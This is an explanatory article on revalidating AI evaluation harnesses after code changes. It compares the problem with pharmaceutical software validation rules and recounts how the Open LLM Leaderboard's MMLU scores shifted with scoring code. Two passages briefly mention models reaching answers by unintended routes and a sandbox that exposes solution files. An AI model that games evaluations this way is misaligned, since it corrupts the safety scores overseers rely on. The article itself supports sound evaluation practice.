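# Revalidating AI Evaluation Harnesses After Version Changes

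## Evaluation harnesses, evaluation records and the validated state

An evaluation harness is the software that builds prompts, runs an AI model on a set of test items or tasks, scores the outputs and combines the scores into a result. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use them. Two well-known open-source examples are the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which the non-profit lab EleutherAI maintains, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*. When a company reports that its model answered 84% of a benchmark's questions, or failed most of the tasks in a test of hacking ability, a harness produced that result.

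Harnesses are ordinary software, and their maintainers often change them to fix bugs, add features or correct test questions. Some of these changes alter scores even when the model under test stays the same. This is a problem for anyone who relies on an older score, especially a developer who released a model partly because it scored low. Drug manufacturers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because their laboratories use software that vendors update.

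### From a test item to a score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark of four-choice questions in 57 subjects. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models and datasets, gives an example MMLU question about how glucose enters a muscle cell. The answer key lists option A, which is that glucose enters through transporter proteins called GLUT4. The dataset stores the question, the four options and the key.

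The harness first turns the stored item into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. A template fixes the text around the question. It might open with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject, then put "Question:" before the question, "Choices:" before the options and "Answer:" at the end. Harnesses often add example questions with answers before the item so that the model follows the expected format. MMLU usually uses five.

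Next, in the model call, the software that serves the model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process to produce text. Settings such as temperature control how random each pick is.

The harness now has to extract an answer, and Hugging Face describes two main ways to do it. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers. The other lets the model generate text and compares it with the permitted answers. The two methods can score the same item differently. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model ranks A highest among the letters A to D but gives some irrelevant word a higher probability as the next token. The model earns a point under the probability method but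 not under the text method.

Last, the harness averages the item scores. Even this step leaves a choice, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out from their experience of building EleutherAI's harness. MMLU's official script averages over all questions. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead moves the result by several percentage points, because subjects differ in size. To see why, take a made-up benchmark with two subjects, where a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one and 150 of 300 in the other:

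$$\frac{90+150}{100+300}=60\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{90\%+50\%}{2}=70\%$$

Free-text answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones. In an introductory example in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, a character named Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The answer key says "pantry", but a model may answer in three sentences. The harness therefore passes the answer to a second model, the judge, which decides whether it agrees with the key. The best automated tools for recognising that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, a difficulty that Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. The judge has its own version and prompt, and it makes errors of its own.

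Agent tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, also need a scaffold, the part of the harness that lets a model act as an agent by supplying its instructions, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. The agent's commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that prevents them from doing damage. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress how much depends on the scaffold. It controls what the model sees at each step, processes its output as a tool call or a final answer, handles errors, condenses the history when it gets too long and ends the run. At each step, the only information the model has from earlier steps is what the scaffold puts back into its prompt. They therefore write a benchmark score as $B(M,H)$, a function of both the model $M$ and the harness $H$, and complain that published tables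 usually name only $M$.

### What can change, and how programmers keep track

Any of the following can change a score while the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) stay the same.

| Part | An example of a change |
|---|---|
| Dataset | Correcting "monocarbylic", a misspelling in option D of the glucose question |
| Prompt template | Dropping the word "Choices:" |
| Worked examples | Putting the same five in a different order |
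| Scoring rule | Accepting "The answer is A" as well as "A" |
| Aggregation | Averaging over subjects instead of questions |
| Scaffold | Allowing an agent 200 steps instead of 50 |
| Sandbox | Cutting off internet access |
| Model-serving software | Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision |
| Judge | Replacing the judge model with its successor |

Evaluators often cannot control the serving software because another company runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published guidance for outside evaluators. That guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It adds that outputs can vary from run to run even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

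Programmers can identify the exact code of a harness by its commit, a saved state of the project's code. Git, the tool usually used to track code changes, labels each commit with a string of letters and digits called a hash. Hugging Face, for example, identifies the copy of EleutherAI's harness that it ran as commit e47e01b. Maintainers also give some commits a more readable version number, such as 1.4.2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests raising the first number for a significant change in the evaluation's design, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. These numbers indicate the kind of edit but little about its effect on scores. A one-line fix to answer extraction would raise only the third number, yet it could easily change a result more than a redesign would.

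Dependencies are the third-party packages the harness uses, for instance to split text into tokens or communicate with a model provider. They have their own versions, so the same commit can behave differently on two computers if one has a newer package installed.

### Evaluation records and the decisions that rest on them

An evaluation record is a stored result together with what is needed to interpret it: the model, harness version, settings, raw outputs and score. A score alone, such as "84% on MMLU", is not an evaluation record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, commit hash, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It cautions that without these details, nobody may be able to interpret or reproduce the logs later.

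Some harnesses record most of this automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log* reference lists fields for the task version, the dataset and its item identifiers, the sandbox, the model and its settings, the commit, the package versions and the scorers. One field records whether the code had uncommitted edits when it ran, in which case the commit hash does not fully identify the code. Each item has an entry with the input, the answer key, the model's output and the score. According to the institute's *Log Files* page, if someone corrects a score with the harness's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can include the editor's name and reason.

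The raw outputs are the most useful part of an evaluation record to store, because an evaluator can apply a corrected scoring rule to them without rerunning the model. If the prompt changes, the evaluator does have to rerun the model, because the stored outputs are responses to the old prompt.

Several AI companies use records like these to make safety decisions. They have published policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they test new models against them. OpenAI reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, met its "High" threshold and fell below "Critical" in biological and chemical evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as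 Mythos 5 on automated tests, and slightly better on some, but other evidence pointed to Mythos 5 as the stronger model in this field. Comparing their test scores is valid only if both models were tested with the same harness, or if someone has measured the difference between the harnesses.

In a hypothetical case, a developer decides in advance to release a model without extra safeguards if it solves fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 15, so the developer releases it. Six months later, the maintainers publish a new version of the harness, and the same model solves 24 tasks under that version.

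### The validated state and change control

A drug laboratory can face much the same situation. To check the purity of a batch, a chemist may use a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that pumps a dissolved sample through a column so that its ingredients come out at different times. A detector records a peak for each ingredient. Software then draws a baseline under the peaks, calculates their areas and reports the impurity's share as a percentage. Suppose the limit is 1.0% and the vendor issues new software that draws the baseline slightly lower. A sample that used to come out at 0.9% now comes out at 1.1%, so the batch fails even though its chemistry hasn't changed.

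Before such a laboratory relies on software, it tests whether the software does its job, and it keeps the evidence. Software is in a validated state when there is current documented evidence that it is fit for its intended use. The evidence must cover the version that is actually running, so an update can leave the laboratory with evidence about a program it no longer uses. The evidence must also cover the intended use, because software that measures a tablet's main ingredient well enough may be unsuitable for measuring traces of an impurity.

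Change control is the procedure that protects this state. Someone proposes the change, assesses what it could affect, tests it and gets approval, and the laboratory records all of this before anyone uses the new version. The assessment determines how much testing to do. A new colour scheme needs almost none, but a new baseline calculation needs measurements on samples of known composition. This renewed testing, which restores the validated state, is called revalidation. If the tests reveal a defect in the *old* calculation, the laboratory also has to do a look-back, a review of results it has already issued, because batches it wrongly passed may be on pharmacy shelves. Pharmaceutical rules require these steps.

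AI evaluation has some parts of a revalidation process. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their procedure to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also asks them to consider whether to rerun the affected portions when they find a fault. However, in January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

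The analogy is also weaker in one respect, because a chemist can test the software on a sample prepared with exactly 1.0% impurity, but nobody can prepare a language model with a hacking ability of exactly 15 tasks in 100.

### Three questions about a changed harness

When a harness changes, "is the evaluation still valid?" runs together three questions that need different evidence:

- Does the new version work?
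- Can anyone compare old scores with new ones?
- Were the old scores right?

The new version works as software if it builds the prompts its programmers intended, extracts answers correctly and gets the arithmetic right. Tests with known correct outputs can largely show whether it does, without any comparison to the old version.

A new harness can work perfectly and still produce scores that should not be compared with the old ones. Comparability depends on how much the change of harness alters a model's score. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where $H_0$ is the old harness and $H_1$ is the new one, this difference is $B(M,H_1)-B(M,H_0)$ for the same model $M$. An evaluator estimates it by running the same models under both harnesses. In the invented case, the estimate is $24-15=9$ tasks, some of which may be due to chance, since a model's outputs vary between runs.

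Whether the old scores were right is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because the rise from 15 to 24 has several possible explanations. The old scaffold may have discarded valid tool calls because of a stray line break. In that case, 15 understated what the model could do, and the release decision was based on a faulty score. The new version may only have raised the limit from 50 steps to 200. Then 15 was a correct count of what the model achieves in 50 steps, and the question is whether 50 steps was a sensible allowance for judging danger. Or the new version may leave solution files in the sandbox where the model can find them, a fault that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions. In that case, 24 is the wrong number. Someone has to read the code and the transcripts to tell which explanation is correct.

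Developers' published change notes show the same distinction. Anthropic corrected a reported score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check caught three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026 and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's system card. An update like that gives readers a second set of results but doesn't establish whether the first set was wrong.

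Agreement between versions would not settle it either, because both may contain the same mistaken answer key. There is often no outside standard to appeal to, and Biderman and colleagues say that language model evaluation has no "correct" answer, only a best one for the context. An evaluator can usually ask whether an error was large enough to matter for the decision. Correcting a defect that hid two solved tasks would raise the developer's score from 15 to 17, still below the cut-off of 20, while correcting one that hid six would raise it to 21.

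## What drug and laboratory rules require after a software change

Different rules govern revalidation and look-backs, and most of the detailed guidance concerns revalidation.

### Validating software again

The fullest American account is the US Food and Drug Administration's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), written for makers of medical devices. It covers software inside a device and software that a factory uses to make or test one.

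The agency's analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 gave it a specific reason to worry about changes. It attributed 242 of the recalls to software failures, and in 192 of those (79%), a change made after the first version shipped had introduced the defect. The figures are old, and they don't show that a change is riskier than a first release, because most programs are changed many times after they are first released. But testing the first release more thoroughly could not have caught most of these defects, since later changes introduced them.

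Under Section 4.7, the manufacturer has to re-establish the software's validation status after any change, even a small one. The first step is a regression analysis, in which someone reads the requirements, source code and existing tests to work out what the change could affect and which regression tests to run. In a regression test, the manufacturer reruns a case that the program handled correctly before and compares the new result with the old one. The manufacturer also has to check that the change itself does what its programmer intended.

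The regression tests check parts of the program that nobody edited but that the change could still disturb. For example, the vendor of a laboratory's chromatography software might rewrite the code that reads detector files so that it supports a new instrument. The code that calculates peak areas stays the same, but it uses the numbers from the file reader. If the new reader rounds them more coarsely, small peaks come out with different areas. A test of the file reader alone would show only that files open correctly. To catch the problem, the laboratory has to run old detector files through the whole program and compare the areas with those it got before.

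The FDA expects regression analysis and testing after any software change, whether it corrects a fault, improves the software or adapts it to a new environment. It also wants the manufacturer to find out why its process let a fault through, because otherwise the same mistake tends to recur.

A regression test compares new results with old ones, so the manufacturer needs to have kept the old ones. The FDA warns that failing to archive test cases and results can make revalidation much more expensive. It also says that software used for testing should be at least equal in quality to the product it helps to develop, and that the manufacturer should keep evidence that the testing software was validated. Otherwise, an error in the test program could hide an error in the product. Where possible, someone who did not work on the design should do the checking.

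Section 4.7 sets no minimum number of tests and no figure for how closely old and new results must agree. The manufacturer decides both, based on the software's complexity and the safety risk, and must be able to defend the decision. Because most programs are too complex to test exhaustively, the FDA also expects inspections, reviews and a controlled development process.

### Matching the effort to the risk

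Full revalidation after every minor update would be slow, and manufacturers asked the FDA for a more flexible approach. The agency responded with *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). This is also guidance for medical devices, although the FDA consulted its drug centre in preparing it. It covers software used in production and quality control, not software inside the device. It replaced section 6 of the 2002 guidance, which covered validation of such software, and left section 4.7 unchanged.

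Under the newer guidance, the manufacturer writes down the intended use of each software function, lists its reasonably foreseeable failures and considers what each would lead to. A failure can be foreseeable without being likely. For example, a power cut may be unlikely in any given month but is foreseeable over the life of a factory. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.

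The FDA illustrates this with a system that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. In one version, a qualified person checks the materials before anyone uses them. A failure could bring the wrong material to the line, but the checker should reject it, so the risk isn't high. In another version, the software also does the checking, so the same mistake could end up in a finished device and the risk is high. The risk differs because in the first version someone would probably notice the failure in time. The agency's list of generally high-risk functions includes measuring or analysing a product, or deciding whether it is acceptable, with little or no human review.

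The classification affects how the manufacturer tests. For a high-risk function, the manufacturer might write out each step and expected result in advance. For other functions, it might let an experienced tester explore the software and try to break it. In some low-risk cases, it may only need to review the vendor's own testing. It should always record the intended use, the risk analysis, the tests, any problems, a conclusion and the name of the person who did the work.

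The risk test also helps decide when a manufacturer reports a change to the FDA. These reporting rules apply only to devices sold under a premarket approval or a humanitarian exemption. Manufacturers of these devices must report changes to their manufacturing methods, which can include software changes. If a change may cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the manufacturer should submit a 30-day notice. Otherwise, the change can usually wait for the annual report. For example, the FDA says that changes to a manufacturing system that tracks workflow and records data generally go in the annual report. If the system also adjusts critical settings such as temperature and pressure by itself, a change to that function may require a 30-day notice.

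The two texts are reasonably consistent. Every change still needs an analysis under section 4.7, and the risk determines how much testing follows. One weakness is that the manufacturer itself classifies the risk, before it has the test results. The recall figures give some reason to doubt how well people predict the effects of a change. A manufacturer that misjudges a change as harmless will also test it less, so it is less likely to discover the mistake.

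Neither guidance document is binding, and a manufacturer may choose another method that satisfies the law, but validation itself is mandatory. Since February 2026, the US device regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate production and quality software and to revalidate it in proportion to the risk of its use.

### The European rules for medicines

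Medicines sold in the European Union fall under its guidelines on good manufacturing practice, and *Annex 11* of those guidelines (European Commission, 2011) covers computerised systems. Under clause 10, a manufacturer should change a computerised system, including its configuration, only in a controlled manner and under a defined procedure. *Annex 11* does not specify what the procedure should contain. *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, an industry training notice, calls these requirements sparse and notes that Annex 15 also applies.

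Most of Annex 15 concerns the qualification and validation of equipment and processes, but its section on change control supplies the missing steps. A manufacturer needs a written procedure for planned changes that may affect product quality, including changes to testing methods. The manufacturer assesses how the change could affect the product, the documentation, the validation and any other system, and plans any requalification needed. Authorised people have to approve the change, and someone reviews the supporting data before final approval. Once the change is in use, the manufacturer checks that it worked, where appropriate.

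Annex 15 is being revised. According to the *Corrigendum* (2026) to the concept paper for the revision, a draft is due in December 2026 and the Commission expects to publish the final version in April 2028.

Under Clause 11 of *Annex 11*, manufacturers should also evaluate their systems periodically, whether or not a particular change prompts it, to confirm that they are still in a valid state. The evaluation covers such things as upgrade history, incidents, deviations and performance. A laboratory needs it even if it follows its change procedure every time, because comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a cumulative shift. Suppose a laboratory accepts a software update as long as a reported impurity shifts by no more than 0.05 percentage points from the previous version. Three updates in a row each lower the result by 0.04 points. All three pass, but together they lower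 it by 0.12 points, so a sample that once read 1.08% now reads 0.96%. If the limit is 1.0%, a batch that would have failed now passes.

In 2025, European inspectors drafted a revision of *Annex 11* with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspection authorities. Under the draft, a periodic review should assess the combined effect of multiple changes to the system and to other systems. It should also find undocumented changes, for instance by auditing the system's configuration. The review then has to establish whether the system needs full or partial revalidation, and whether any findings affected product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

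The draft is also much more specific than the 2011 text about individual changes. It places configuration, hardware, software components, the platform and the operating system under change control. A significant change that may affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity should lead to requalification and validation. If another company runs the software, the draft says the manufacturer should have a contract that settles how the provider releases new versions and whether the manufacturer can test them beforehand, though the manufacturer remains fully responsible. Many web services update automatically, and a laboratory that depends on one without such a contract may learn of a new version only when its results change.

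This draft is not yet in force, and manufacturers work under the 2011 version until the Commission publishes a final text. The consultation closed in October 2025. Under the *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's inspectors were to give the Commission the final text in the last quarter of 2026.

### Changes to the measurement itself

Sometimes new software works correctly but produces different measurements from the old version. In this case, drug laboratories can use ICH Q14 (2023), a guideline on developing analytical procedures. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. An analytical procedure is the full set of instructions for a measurement, including how to prepare the sample, run the instrument and calculate the result.

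ICH Q14 lets a company begin with an analytical target profile, which states what the measurement has to achieve without specifying how. A hypothetical profile might require measuring an impurity at levels from 0.05% to 1.5%, with an error of no more than 0.03 percentage points. When the company wants to change the procedure, it can hold the new version to the same profile. It first assesses the risk, based on the importance of the test, the complexity of the technology and the extent of the change. It then revalidates the aspects of performance that the change affects. For a substantial change, it also runs representative samples through the old and new procedures and compares the results.

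The comparison is meant to show how the new procedure's results differ from the old one's, even if the new procedure passes validation. A new procedure might satisfy the target profile and still give results 0.02 points higher than the old one on every sample. That wouldn't be a reason to reject it, but anyone plotting the impurity over several years would see a jump at the changeover and might attribute it to a manufacturing problem.

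ICH Q14 is also linked to an arrangement in which a company and a regulator agree in advance which features of a procedure are essential and how the company will report changes to them. The list might include the column material, for example, but not the make of the pump. Both sides then know before any change whether the company can make it and report it later or must wait for approval. This is stricter than classifying each change as it arises, because the company makes its judgement before it has a particular change it wants to make.

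### Looking back at results already issued

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to retest past batches just because a newer version of its software exists. A result from software that was in a validated state stands unless someone has a reason to think it was wrong.

For medicines sold in the United States, 21 CFR 211.192, a binding regulation on drug manufacturing, requires manufacturers to thoroughly investigate any unexplained discrepancy and any failure of a batch to meet its specifications, even if the batch has already been distributed. The investigation must extend to other batches of the same drug, and to other drugs, that may have been associated with the problem. The manufacturer must also keep a written record of the investigation, including its conclusions and follow-up. The regulation does not mention software, but it applies when software causes the discrepancy. If a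 chemist finds that a program miscalculated the impurity in one batch, every other batch analyzed with that program may be associated with the same problem.

ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, is more direct about earlier results. The standard is voluntary, but a laboratory has to meet it to get accredited. Its clause on nonconforming work applies when any part of a laboratory's work departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. The laboratory must then evaluate how significant the problem is, including by analyzing the impact on previous results, and decide whether the work is acceptable. Where necessary, it notifies customers and recalls the work.

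A separate clause of the same standard requires a laboratory to authorise, document and validate changes to its information management system, including configuration changes, before putting them into use. So a laboratory that corrects a faulty formula has obligations under both clauses, because validating the new formula doesn't correct the reports it has already sent out.

Clause 13 of the European Commission's 2011 annex is vaguer. It requires manufacturers to assess incidents, identify the root cause of critical ones and take corrective and preventive action, but does not explicitly address past results. The PIC/S draft would go somewhat further. It would also require manufacturers investigating a significant deviation to determine any impact on product quality, patient safety or data integrity, which would be hard to do without examining earlier batches.

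| | Revalidation | Look-back |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A change to the software | Evidence that issued results may be wrong |
| Question | Is the new version fit for use? | Which results were wrong, and did the errors matter? |
| Evidence | Impact analysis and tests of the new version | Cause of the defect, versions and dates affected, raw data from those runs |
| Possible outcome | Approval, more work or rejection | Results stand, or the laboratory corrects or withdraws them |

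A new feature normally calls for revalidation alone. A defect found in unchanged software calls for a look-back and usually a halt to the affected work. A bug fix calls for both revalidation and a look-back. People are most likely to forget the look-back after a bug fix, because the problem seems to be resolved.

A look-back doesn't have to mean redoing everything. Say that a laboratory discovers that one version of its software, in use from March to September, under-reported an impurity by as much as 0.15 percentage points. The limit is 1.0%, and the laboratory passed 60 batches in that period. If $r$ is the reported value, $e$ the largest possible error and $L$ the limit, only batches with

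$$r + e > L$$

can have been over the limit. Here that means batches reported above 0.85%. If there are eight of them, the laboratory can set the other 52 aside as far as the pass or fail decision goes, though it may still owe somebody corrected figures. It reprocesses the stored detector data for the eight, finds perhaps three above 1.0%, and has to decide whether to recall those three.

This works only because the laboratory knows which version produced each result, can put an upper bound on the error and can still read the raw data. Without the bound, it would have to reprocess all 60. Under clause 17 of the European Commission's 2011 annex, a manufacturer should test that it will still be able to retrieve its archived data before it makes a relevant change to its equipment or programs. Otherwise, a software update can make the data needed to check the previous version irretrievable.

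### How far the rules fit an evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is mostly ordinary code, but it tests a language model and sometimes uses another as a judge. European regulators have been considering how far manufacturers may rely on such models. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* included a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence, which covered validation, change control and performance monitoring for AI models in drug manufacturing.

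Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* explains that the draft concerns critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they do not keep learning while in use) and deterministic (they always give the same output for the same input). Under the draft, large language models should not be used in critical applications. The draft attracted about 1,300 comments and was not final in early November 2026, so the wording may change.

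The exclusion in the draft concerns models that do the measuring or deciding, so it doesn't put a harness beyond the reach of pharmaceutical validation just because the harness tests a language model. The model under test corresponds to the chemist's sample, and the harness corresponds to the instrument. A sample doesn't have to be deterministic. Tablets from the same batch differ slightly, so laboratories test several.

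Section 4.7 is therefore easy to apply to much of a harness. The code that builds prompts, extracts answers and averages scores should give the same output for the same input, apart from any deliberate random sampling, so a programmer can run stored cases through the old and new versions and compare the outputs.

The analogy fits changes to the prompt and scaffold less well. A new scoring rule, like a new baseline calculation, works on stored data. A reworded prompt or a higher step limit is more like a new column in the chromatograph, which requires the chemist to run the samples again. ICH Q14 is a better guide to these changes than section 4.7 because it covers changes to the measurement and provides for comparing the old and new procedures on real samples.

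Under the FDA's risk test, how much testing a harness needs depends on how people use its score. If the developer in the hacking example relies on the cut-off alone and nobody reads the transcripts, the harness determines, with little human review, whether a product is acceptable. The agency lists that as a high-risk function. The risk is lower if specialists read the transcripts and weigh several other kinds of evidence, because they are more likely to notice a fault in the harness. The same harness could therefore be high-risk at one company and lower-risk at another, or its risk could change from year to year at the same company.

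The judge is a harder problem because it makes a language model part of the instrument. If the score informs a safety decision, a drug regulator following the draft would consider this a critical use and rule the judge out. Evaluators can't easily comply. Drug manufacturers can usually take their measurements without a language model, but an evaluator with thousands of free-text answers has few alternatives besides paying people to read them. An instrument also doesn't have to be perfectly repeatable to be useful. An evaluator can have people grade a few hundred answers, run the judge on the same answers several times, and measure how often its grades are wrong and how often they change between runs. The exclusion seems too strict for AI evaluation, but its reasoning suggests that a replacement judge needs new measurements of this kind, however good the model is said to be.

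The draft permits generative AI for non-critical uses if qualified people take responsibility for checking that its outputs suit the purpose. If a model advises a human decision-maker, the manufacturer may test the model less, but it must then train and monitor the person as it would for any manual process, and the person may have to review every output. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the column in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a case in which such review was not enough. A client used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each classification. Every one looked reasonable. When Bhandari's team compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every incident at one site as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile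 products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave a low score when it did not find words such as "sterile".

A new judge model could fail in the same way, for instance by marking down correct answers in one subject or in an unfamiliar format. People who spot-check individual verdicts may agree with nearly all of them. To find the pattern, an evaluator would have to group the verdicts by subject and format, then compare each group with the old judge's verdicts and with human grades.

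## How the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores changed with its code

From 2023 to 2025, Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly shared language models. Anyone could submit a model, which Hugging Face then tested with EleutherAI's harness, using spare time on its computing cluster. It stored the results in a public dataset. According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the project began when a Hugging Face team tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible, because developers reported scores without reproducible code. The leaderboard would use the same program to give every model the same questions in the same order.

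The program turned out to have faults, and some of its benchmarks became too easy. With each change, the maintainers had to decide what to do with the scores already on the leaderboard. These scores mattered much less than a safety evaluation's, but the maintainers explained most of their changes publicly, often with numbers from before and after.

### Three ways to score one MMLU question

At first the leaderboard averaged four benchmarks, including MMLU. In 2023, users noticed that Meta's largest LLaMA model, LLaMA-65B, scored about 49% on MMLU there, although Meta's paper had reported about 64%. Falcon-40B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, scored higher than LLaMA-65B on the board. In a discussion thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them. The programmer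 who had implemented MMLU for Meta's paper then posted the prompt, which was an ordinary one with the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:".

To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through three programs. One was the original code from the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, which Meta had adapted. The other two were Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) harness and the version of EleutherAI's harness that the leaderboard used. All three took their questions from the same dataset and put five worked examples before each one. The prompts differed slightly. For instance, the original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, while EleutherAI's harness omitted it and added the word "Choices:".

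The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer. In the question about how glucose enters a muscle cell, the correct option is "A. via protein transporters called GLUT4" and one of the wrong ones is "C. via hexokinase". In a hypothetical case, a model reads the prompt and gives these probabilities to the next token: 0.30 to A, 0.10 to B, 0.20 to C, 0.05 to D and 0.35 to an irrelevant word.

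The original code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters. A has the highest, so the code marks the answer correct. HELM requires the model to generate the letter, and the model generates the irrelevant word instead, so HELM marks the answer wrong.

EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. If an answer consists of the tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n$, its probability after the prompt is

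$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=p(t_1)\times p(t_2\mid t_1)\times\dots\times p(t_n\mid t_1,\dots,t_{n-1})$$

To keep the example simple, count each word as one token, ignore punctuation and suppose that once the letter is in place, the model gives each following word a probability of 0.8. Option A has five words after the letter and option C has two:

$$P(A)=0.30\times 0.8^5\approx 0.098 \qquad P(C)=0.20\times 0.8^2=0.128$$

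C has the highest probability, so the model gets no point. The correct answer, A, scored lower because it is longer, and each extra token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. A programmer can compensate by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by its number of tokens. That gives about −0.39 for A and −0.69 for C, so A now scores highest and the model gets the point. The same model can therefore pass or fail this question depending on a few lines of code.

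### What the three programs did to the scores

Hugging Face's results, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
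| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

In the table, Falcon-40B beats LLaMA-65B on MMLU by 3.9 points under EleutherAI's harness and loses to it by 7.8 under the original code. At least for this benchmark, that contradicts one user's argument in the discussion that the absolute numbers hardly mattered because every model got the same prompt and their relative quality would still show. One of the harness's developers replied that comparing full answers was closer to typical practice in the field. The developer thought the choice shouldn't matter, and that if it did, "that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

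The weakest models gained under EleutherAI's harness. Falcon-7B scored 25.4% under the original code, no better than random guessing on a four-choice test (25%), but 35.0% under the harness. Hugging Face does not explain this. One plausible reason is that a weak model hasn't learned to connect a letter with the option beside it, but can still assign a higher probability to a true sentence than to a false one. If so, the harness scores reflected some real knowledge that the letter test missed, and it isn't obvious that they were wrong for these models. But the harness was much worse at telling models apart, with a gap of 19 points between the best and worst of the eight, compared with 38 under the original code.

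The original code's scores and HELM's differ by at most 2.5 points on every model. This is a little surprising, because the original code compares probabilities (likelihood scoring), while HELM checks the text the model generates (generated-answer scoring). The choice between these methods made little difference for these eight models. Most of the gap seems to have come from scoring full answers instead of letters, though Hugging Face did not measure the effect of the prompts separately.

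In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user blamed a second possible cause, a fault in how the harness split text into tokens, which for some reason lowered the scores of only LLaMA models. According to this user, a later commit raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and brought LLaMA-65B to 63.7%. EleutherAI's contributors merged two changes to the code around this time, and nobody in the thread reported how much each one affected the scores.

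### Choosing between likelihoods and generated answers

Hugging Face considered whether any of the three methods was best. One option was to choose the method with the highest average score, on the theory that it best shows what the models can do. Hugging Face thought this would favour the original code, but in its own figures HELM averages 42.6% over the eight models and the original code 42.3%, a difference too small to choose between them. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four letters helps weak models too much, because the program rules out every irrelevant answer for them.

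Likelihood scoring often can't be used on closed models, because the companies that make them don't reveal token probabilities. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as the reason their leaderboard has models generate a letter. But Claude 3 replied in complete sentences despite the worked examples, so they had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter. Claude 2 accepted prompts only in a particular conversational format, so they had to rewrite its prompts. A harness therefore can't always give every model exactly the same text.

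They compared their HELM results with the scores that developers had reported for 25 models. HELM's scores were lower for all eight closed models, by between 1.4 and 5.0 points. Claude 2.1 had the largest gap, with 78.5% reported and 73.5% under HELM. Sixteen of the 17 open models came within 2 points, and the exception, Mistral 7B, scored 3.5 points lower. Developers of closed models may have used more favourable prompts, or HELM's prompts may have suited those models badly, and the comparison can't show which. Prompting can have an effect of this size. Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra with an elaborate method that has the model reason before answering, and 83.7% for the same model with the usual five examples.

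### The first rerun

While Hugging Face was writing up its findings, contributors changed EleutherAI's harness so that its MMLU scores would match those from the original code. One contributor reported that the new version scored LLaMA-13B at 46.9%, the same as in Meta's paper, and LLaMA-7B at 32.2%, below the paper's 35.1%.

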